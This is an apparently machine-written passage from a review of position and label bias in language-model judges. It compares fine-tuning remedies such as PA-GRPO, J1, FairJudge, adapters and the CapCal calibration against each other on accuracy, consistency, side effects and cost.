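The added gain for Qwen3-32B is small even though plain GRPO had left almost 13 points of room for improvement. It is positive on all seven benchmarks, so it is probably real. But the results are averages of three training runs, and the paper does not report how much those runs differed.

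### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Comparing the trained models with Llama's starting consistency of 25.2% on MT-Bench exaggerates the effect of training, because the untrained model had to answer directly while the model trained with PA-GRPO reasoned first. The model trained with plain GRPO also reasons first in the paper's sample transcripts. Zheng and colleagues also tested the untrained Llama with reasoning and the PA-GRPO version without it.

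| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench consistency | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 25.2% | 43.6% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 80.6% | 74.9% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| PA-GRPO, with reasoning | 88.0% | 78.3% |

Reasoning alone accounts for 43 points of the 63-point rise on MT-Bench. Plain GRPO adds about 12, and the changes specific to PA-GRPO add about 7. On RewardBench, the untrained model with reasoning reached 76.2%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached after plain GRPO.

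Training is still useful to a developer who wants short answers. Llama trained with PA-GRPO was more consistent without reasoning than the untrained model was with reasoning, by 17 points on MT-Bench and 8 points on average.

### Accuracy and the other baselines

PA-GRPO was more accurate than plain GRPO in 19 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B on RewardBench (84.4% against 86.8%) and Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench (59.4% against 61.4%).

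The comparison also included PriDe, UniBias, CalibraEval (a calibration method for judges) and PIF (the supervised method of Xue and colleagues). At least one baseline was more accurate than PA-GRPO in 7 of the 21 combinations, by up to 2.8 points. PIF was the most accurate baseline in five of those seven. For Llama on RewardBench, for example, PIF's accuracy was 73.7% and PA-GRPO's was 71.0%.

PIF's results varied more, however. After PIF, Llama's consistency was 84.6% on MT-Bench but only 37.1% on PreferenceBench, where plain GRPO reached 85.1%. Qwen3-8B's consistency on PreferenceBench fell 6 points to 64.2% after PIF.

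Some of the published accuracies are incompatible with the other reported figures. By the earlier identity for pairs, Llama's accuracy on JudgeBench after PA-GRPO should be at most about 53%, but the reported figure is 57.1%. Qwen3-8B's reported accuracy of 56.6% on TinyMMLU after plain GRPO is too low given its consistency of 83.7% and consistent accuracy of 76.0%. Differences of a few points in accuracy therefore deserve little weight, especially on JudgeBench.

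Plain GRPO also removed most of the imbalance between labels. On MT-Bench, Llama's RStd fell from 36.4 points to 3.6 after plain GRPO and to 1.9 after PA-GRPO. On JudgeBench, it fell from 21.6 to 6.0 after plain GRPO, but only to 9.2 after PA-GRPO.

One transcript shows that a preference for a label or position can persist even when a model reasons before choosing. Two models judged a pair of replies to a riddle about Thomas, who is very healthy but goes to the hospital every day. The model trained with plain GRPO chose "A" in both orders, so it picked a different reply each time. After the swap, it wrote that B might be more detailed, then chose A for its structure. The model trained with PA-GRPO picked the same reply in both orders.

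### What each part contributes

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama with each of the two changes separately. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 66.1% | 74.9% | 60.8% |
| With the agreement reward | 65.9% | 76.0% | 61.5% |
| With the group-wide average | 66.7% | 76.2% | 62.2% |
| With both (PA-GRPO) | 68.7% | 78.3% | 63.9% |

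Each change alone added just over one point of consistency, and together they added 3.4. The agreement reward on its own slightly lowered accuracy, as one might expect, since it ignores correctness. Nearly half of the accuracy gain in the last row comes from the doubtful JudgeBench figure. Without that benchmark, PA-GRPO's average accuracy is 1.6 points above plain GRPO's.

Increasing the weight on agreement, λ, from 1 to 2 slightly lowered both average consistency, to 77.7%, and accuracy, to 67.9%. With λ = 0.5, they were 76.6% and 68.4%.

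The number of orders mattered somewhat more. Five orders worked better than the four rotations alone. Using all 24 raised consistent accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times as much compute, so the researchers kept five.

### Rewarding only judges that are right twice

In the earlier *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges to reason before giving a verdict. One version of their reward is 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no reward for giving the same wrong verdict twice.

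This reward requires knowing which answer is better, so the researchers made 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was designed to be worse. For 17,000 pairs, a model produced the worse answer by distorting a request that someone had typed into a chatbot and answering the distorted version. The other 5,000 pairs each contained a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem.

They tested three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter judge to compare two answers. The first showed the judge each pair in one random order. The second showed it both orders and rewarded each verdict separately, while the third showed it both orders and used the stricter reward. A fourth judge scored each answer on its own from 0 to 10, so order could not affect it, but it could give both answers the same score. In training, it was rewarded if the better answer got the higher score.

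PPE Correctness, the first benchmark in the table, contains answers to problems whose solutions can be checked, such as maths and coding.

| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | PPE, flips or ties | PPE, consistent accuracy | PPE, average accuracy | JudgeBench, flips or ties | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, accuracy in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% | 37.4% | 32.3% | 67.4%, 42.3% |
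| One random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 48.3%, 59.4% |
| Both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 63.1%, 51.4% |
| Reward for being right twice | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 45.4% | 52.3%, 64.6% |
| Separate scores | 9.4% | 53.8% | | 8.0% | 57.7% | |

Showing the judge both orders did not change its flip rate on PPE. The stricter reward cut the flip rate by 8 points but left average accuracy almost unchanged.

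The stricter reward did not remove the order effect on JudgeBench either. The judge's accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders, about as much as without the reward, but the order with the higher accuracy had switched.

Part of the large lead in this table for the judge that scores answers separately comes from how the measure treats ties and flips. If a tie counts as half right, its accuracy on PPE is 53.8 + 9.4/2 = 58.5%, almost the same as the 58.3% for the judge trained with the stricter reward. On JudgeBench it still leads by about 3 points. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-weight version of each type. By the same calculation, the version that compared two answers was slightly more accurate on both benchmarks, although it flipped on 21% to 22% of the pairs.

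Taking several samples reduced ties and raised consistent accuracy for both types of judge. The version of *J1* published in 2026 adds a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge that learned both to score single answers and to compare pairs. It outperformed OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

### Other judges trained by reinforcement learning

Several later papers also train judges with GRPO or related methods. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) first uses a small set of selected examples to teach a judge to reason, then rewards its verdicts according to fixed rules. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Equivalent Initial State GRPO.

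Cai and colleagues cite two 2026 papers as examples of training that reduces position bias, but neither gives strong evidence of this. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, address twelve biases, including preferences for long, confident or first-placed answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of answers in which a misleading cue favours the worse one. For position bias, the cue is that the worse answer comes first.

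The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. The last column below is stricter, since a JudgeBench verdict counts only if it is right in both orders.

| Training | Correct verdicts lost to a cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Supervised examples only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% | 41.4% |
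| GRPO only | 12.7% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 49.1% |
| Both, without misleading cues | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Both, with misleading cues | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

After training with the cues, the judge was more accurate on pairs with a misleading cue than on pairs without one. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both, so this one may have learned to choose against them. For position, that would mean replacing a preference for the first answer with a preference for the second. The main measure would not detect this, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

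The results in the last column are also evidence against a real gain in order consistency. On JudgeBench and three other benchmarks that require the right verdict in both orders, adding the cues lowered the score by 0.7 to 3.7 points compared with the same training without them. Most of the improvement over the untrained model again came from ordinary training for correct verdicts.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained in three stages, of which only the second addresses answer order. In that stage, direct preference optimization teaches the judge to prefer sound judgments over ones swayed by order, length or format. The third stage uses GRPO with a "consistency reward", but this rewards agreement between the judge's comparison of two answers and the scores it gives each one separately.

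This agreement between comparing and scoring rose from 60.6% for the original model to 65.5% for the trained judge. However, the reward formula in the paper compares the judge's verdict with reference scores, not with the judge's own scores, so the reward is closer to an ordinary reward for correctness. Leaving out the second stage lowered agreement with human verdicts from 76.8% to 75.7% on one benchmark. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped.

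## What fine-tuning leaves behind and what it costs

After training with PA-GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B picked the same answer in both orders for 87.2% of the pairs in PreferenceBench. In that test, as in training, an answer's label changed whenever its position did. Consistency fell to 62.8% when Zheng and colleagues changed only the labels, and to 66.9% when they changed only the order.

### When labels and order change separately

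The table gives the trained model's consistency and accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Both change, consistency | Accuracy | Only labels change, consistency | Accuracy | Only order changes, consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0 | 77.6 | 92.2 | 76.7 | 85.1 | 77.4 |
| JudgeBench | 58.3 | 57.1 | 79.0 | 56.3 | 45.5 | 55.0 |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2 | 86.2 | 62.8 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
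| RewardBench | 82.7 | 71.0 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.0 | 71.6 |
| ARC | 92.9 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 80.7 | 91.9 | 80.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 81.9 | 67.9 | 83.8 | 63.5 | 80.5 | 64.3 |
| GPQA | 57.2 | 32.1 | 67.2 | 22.0 | 65.0 | 27.9 |

On JudgeBench, the remaining bias is mostly position bias. Consistency was 79.0% when only the labels changed but 45.5% when only the order changed, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

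On PreferenceBench, some of what the model learned seems to work only in the layout it trained on. Each separate test apparently puts A above B, the ordinary layout, in half of its prompts and B above A in the other half. If the model is right on about 86% of the ordinary prompts, its average of 74% or 75% means it is right on only about 63% of the others. Accuracy on ARC also fell by more than 8 points in both separate tests, and when only the labels changed, accuracy on GPQA fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

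This matters little to a developer who always puts A above B, but it weakens the claim that the model has learned to ignore labels and positions. Zheng and colleagues do not report the separate tests for the untrained model or for plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much of either bias the training removed.

They also tested the trained model with a rewritten prompt, and its preference for particular labels hardly changed. RStd rose from 1.9 to 2.5 points on MT-Bench and fell from 9.2 to 8.6 on JudgeBench. But the new prompt includes an instruction to ignore order and labels, which may itself have reduced the bias.

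### Moving to a new set of questions

Guda and colleagues trained small adapters without an answer key and tested each one on datasets it had not seen. They conclude that the training generally transfers well, but in their detailed results for Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of training and test data, and the flip rate rose in nine. Six of the 12 combinations are shown here.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, before | After | Flip rate, before | After |
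|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | QASC | 48.9% | 24.0% | 65.4% | 89.2% |
| ARC | MedMCQA | 37.0% | 35.4% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| TeleQnA | QASC | 48.9% | 13.7% | 65.4% | 99.5% |
| TeleQnA | ARC | 51.8% | 43.4% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| MedMCQA | ARC | 51.8% | 48.9% | 51.7% | 41.3% |
| MedMCQA | TeleQnA | 45.4% | 41.5% | 55.7% | 45.1% |

The favourable conclusion appears to rest on a mistake in the averages. The paper reports that the adapter trained on ARC cut the flip rate by an average of 65% and raised accuracy by 22% on the other three datasets. However, these numbers match the results of adapters trained on each of those three datasets. The ARC adapter raised the flip rate by an average of 21% and lowered accuracy by 21%.

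This training aims to reduce the variance of each option's probability across orders, and that variance still fell in all 12 combinations, perhaps because of near-ties between options like those on MedMCQA. A developer who tracked only this variance would therefore have missed the damage.

Fine-tuning on one dataset sometimes helps on another. An adapter trained on ARC raised Phi-2's accuracy on QASC from 15.8% to 92.7%. But in the results table, some rows for adapters trained on different datasets are identical in all but one column, which suggests copying errors and makes the exact figures hard to trust.

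### A trained reranker that still gains from calibration

If training had removed a model's bias completely, correcting for the bias afterwards would change nothing. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, ran this test on rerankers with a correction called CapCal. Like contextual calibration, it estimates the bias from an empty input, in this case the query and the numbered list with placeholder text instead of the passages. It then subtracts any preference among the numbers from the reranker's real probabilities:

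score(d) = P(d) − α × (P_empty(d) − 1/K)

Here K is the number of passages still to be ranked. The factor α is larger when the reranker's probabilities are more evenly spread, because a model relies more on position when its confidence is low.

Suppose the probabilities for passages 1 to 4 are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 with placeholders, and 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 with the real passages. With α = 1, the scores are 0.20, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, so passage 2 replaces passage 1 at the top.

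Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on shuffled lists, as RankZephyr's developers had done with a larger model. On a 2019 web search test, fine-tuning raised nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) from 49.2 to 61.2, and adding CapCal raised it to 65.5. On the 2022 test, CapCal raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's score from 65.7 to 68.2 but lowered RankZephyr's from 75.1 to 74.6.

The researchers conclude that small models keep a bias that shuffled training data cannot remove. That is plausible, but RankZephyr differs from the small model in more than size. CapCal also restricts the output to valid rankings, which could explain part of the gain if the uncorrected model did not have that restriction. A direct test would shuffle the lists given to the trained model and measure how much its rankings change.

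### Mistakes that a swap no longer reveals

A judge that picks the wrong answer in both orders still counts as consistent on that pair. The share of such pairs is consistency minus consistent accuracy. The table gives this share for the MT-Bench results of Zheng and colleagues, and its last column uses the accuracy identity for pairs.

| Model | Right twice | Flipped | Wrong twice | Share of wrong verdicts that survive a swap |
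|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 22.2% | 74.8% | 3.0% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PA-GRPO | 71.7% | 12.0% | 16.3% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.4% | 43.7% | 6.9% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, PA-GRPO | 72.0% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 68% |

Training improved both judges. Llama's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 77.6%, and it correctly judged about four in five of the pairs on which its verdict stopped flipping. Before training, a developer could have found nearly all of Llama's mistakes by swapping the answers, but after training this check misses almost three quarters of its mistakes.

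Plain GRPO left nearly as many pairs wrong in both orders (15.2%), so the reward for agreement is not the main cause of these errors. Once a judge stops changing its answer when the order changes, it will sometimes pick the wrong answer in both orders on difficult pairs.

Strong models without any such training show the same pattern. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and changed each question in up to ten ways, including reordering and relabelling the options, with three variants of each kind of change. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For all of these consistent errors where the order or labels changed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

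That last result is largely due to how the researchers measured consistency. Each score is based on only four answers, and on the usual scale for four options, a single different answer lowers it to about 0.6. A multiple-choice question can therefore hardly reach 0.8 unless all four answers agree. Inconsistent answers were still wrong more often than consistent ones (34% compared with 6%).

Asking a second judge helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n measurements with correlation ρ gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

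n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise checking a labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new subject.

### Effects on other abilities

Brown and McIlroy measured Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) to check whether training on order-free exam questions had damaged its general language ability.

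| Model | Before | After order-free training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

The base model's perplexity rose by less than 1% after order-free training and slightly more after ordinary training, so the order-free format did no measurable harm of its own. The chat version's perplexity fell by 10%, an apparent improvement, but Brown and McIlroy suspect that the training undid some of the earlier training that had taught the model to follow instructions. Perplexity would not reveal that loss, because a model could become better at predicting encyclopedia articles while becoming worse at doing what a user asks.

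Training for one task can also reduce accuracy on another. In the PA-GRPO comparison, PIF, a supervised method from Xue and colleagues, lowered Llama's accuracy on PreferenceBench from 60.8% to 54.3%, even though consistency rose from 22.6% to 37.1%. The reported consistency and consistent accuracy imply that accuracy after training was about 57%, so the true loss may be nearer 4 points than 6.5. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen3-8B but rose by 4.4 for Qwen3-32B. Xue and colleagues designed PIF for multiple-choice questions, and Zheng and colleagues adapted it to judging, so the losses may partly reflect the adaptation.

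We know much less about the effects on open-ended writing, instruction following and safety. Zheng and colleagues leave open-ended writing to later work, partly because it is hard to decide whether two long texts have the same meaning. One of their benchmarks, RewardBench, includes pairs that test how a model judges safe replies and refusals, but not whether the model itself refuses harmful requests. Neither they, Guda and colleagues, nor Brown and McIlroy report whether their trained models still refuse such requests or follow detailed instructions.

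Zheng and colleagues also trained and tested only in English. Li and colleagues found much larger position gaps in some other languages, so success in English is weak evidence that fine-tuning works in other languages.

An adapter limits the risk of side effects because a developer can switch it off. Guda and colleagues suggest attaching theirs only when the model answers multiple-choice questions, which leaves the original model unchanged for everything else.

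### When the order carries meaning

Reordering the options is a fair test only if it leaves the meaning unchanged. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoToR* that some MMLU questions end with "none of the above", which no longer makes sense at the top of the list. Options such as "both A and B" are worse, because they refer to different answers after a reshuffle.

Questions with options such as "both A and B" can corrupt training that rewards consistency. Reordering the options may make that answer wrong, yet the answer key still marks it as correct. Zheng and colleagues kept only questions that Llama answered inconsistently, and this filter would tend to favour such questions unless someone removed them first.

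Documents can also depend on their order. In a conversation, a later instruction may cancel an earlier one, and in a set of undated drafts, the order may be the only clue to which is current. Methods that hide the order from the model assume that inputs have none, which He and colleagues count as a shared weakness. Fine-tuning on shuffled examples is less rigid, since the model still receives the order and could learn when to use it. But nothing in the training teaches this if order never matters in the examples.

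Yoon and colleagues handle mixed inputs by running two versions of the model on every question: the ordinary model, which uses order, and an order-free version, which does not. They add 0.2 to the ordinary model's highest answer probability, then use the answer from whichever version has the higher value. If the ordinary model gives D 50% and the order-free model gives B 65%, the method compares 0.70 with 0.65 and answers D. On MMLU, this made answers less dependent on order while preserving the original performance. The method uses confidence to judge whether order matters, so it can still choose wrongly when a model is confident for a bad reason.

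### Training against cue phrases and familiar wording

Most of the training studies target positions and labels, but two address other words in the prompt. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two-option questions that contained claims such as "90% of people choose X". The claim supported the right answer only half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. When the claim was misleading, the model received a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for following the claim.

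The method avoids a problem in the judge training by Zhou and colleagues, where the cue always favoured the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to oppose the cue. The next table shows accuracy on 246 validation questions when the cue favoured the right answer and when it favoured the wrong one. For position, the two columns show accuracy with the right answer first and second.

| Cue | Before, favours right | Before, favours wrong | Difference | After, favours right | After, favours wrong | Difference |
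|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 71.3% | 63.3% | 8.0 | 78.3% | 68.7% | 9.6 |
| Expert opinion | 69.5% | 60.5% | 9.0 | 89.4% | 74.0% | 15.4 |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 32.9 | 81.7% | 73.9% | 7.8 |
| Position | 92.3% | 41.0% | 51.3 | 87.8% | 63.0% | 24.8 |

Accuracy with a misleading cue improved in every case. The cue's influence, the better measure of bias, shrank only for irrelevant information and position. It did not shrink for the majority claims used in training, and it grew for expert opinions. The model seems to have become better at answering the questions, but it is less clear that it became better at ignoring what other people think. Still, its position gap halved without any training on position.

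After supervised training on the same data, the model scored 73.6% in both positions, leaving no position gap. This result is suspicious because the smaller model in the study also had identical scores in both positions after supervised training.

*AbstRaL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write abstract solutions to school maths problems, rewarding solutions that are close to the correct one. Models without the reinforcement learning step scored far lower on both the original problems and altered versions. Models trained without the reward for closeness did worse than models given only worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores on altered problems may simply reflect better maths, so the drop in score from original to altered wording is the more relevant measure of token bias.

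These studies show that training can make models more robust to some changes in wording. They do not test the kind of change that Jiang and colleagues made to the Linda problem, so we don't know whether either method would help there.

### What the remedies cost

Fine-tuning is a one-time cost, while judging both orders requires paying for an extra call for every pair. Guda and colleagues estimate that one training run for a 3-billion-weight model costs $6 to $9. They also list training times of 91 to 143 seconds, which would cost about 12 cents at their hourly rate, so the true cost may be much lower. If a call to a judge costs a tenth of a cent, a $9 run pays for itself after 9,000 pairs, provided the trained model is as good and costs no more to run.

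PA-GRPO needs more compute because the model writes 16 or 40 answers to every training item in each of two passes. Zheng and colleagues do not report what the training cost.

For multiple choice, voting over many orders of the options costs less than you would expect from the number of calls. Guda and colleagues process the question once, store the result, and process only the options again for each order. With a 100-token question, 60 tokens of options and 24 orders, this takes 100 + 24 × 60 = 1,540 tokens instead of 3,840. They estimate that voting costs $1 to $2 per dataset, so one training run costs as much as voting on three to nine datasets.

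| Remedy | Cost before use | Cost per decision | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A training run and suitable data | One call | Model weights |
| Judging both orders | None | Two calls | None |
| Voting over 24 orders | None | 24 calls, or fewer tokens with storage | None, but storage needs control of the model |
| CapCal | None | One extra pass, without the passages | Output probabilities |
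| Thinking mode | None | Often thousands of extra tokens | A thinking model |

With the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, CapCal's extra pass gave better results on nine of ten datasets than reranking ten shuffled copies of each list. With the 8B model, it did better on six.

Thinking can take much longer than judging again with the answers in a second order. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B wrote a median of 3,319 thinking tokens per judgment and took 117 seconds on a laptop. A decision model of the same size, which returns probabilities without writing reasoning, took 0.70 seconds. Thinking did improve accuracy, and the thinking judge scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

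Thinking also makes judges more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested judges for several biases, including position bias but not a preference for longer answers, and found that thinking raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%. A developer who already pays for thinking to improve accuracy gets this added consistency at no extra cost.

For some judges, judging each pair in a second order may help very little. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found position bias in every decision model it tested but in none of its 2026 language model judges. For the decision models, averaging both orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. But the result for language models may not hold for closer comparisons, such as the hard pairs on which GPT-5.5 tended to pick the design shown first. Testing a few hundred pairs from the intended task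 in both orders shows whether there is a bias to remove, and costs far less than a training run on a large model.
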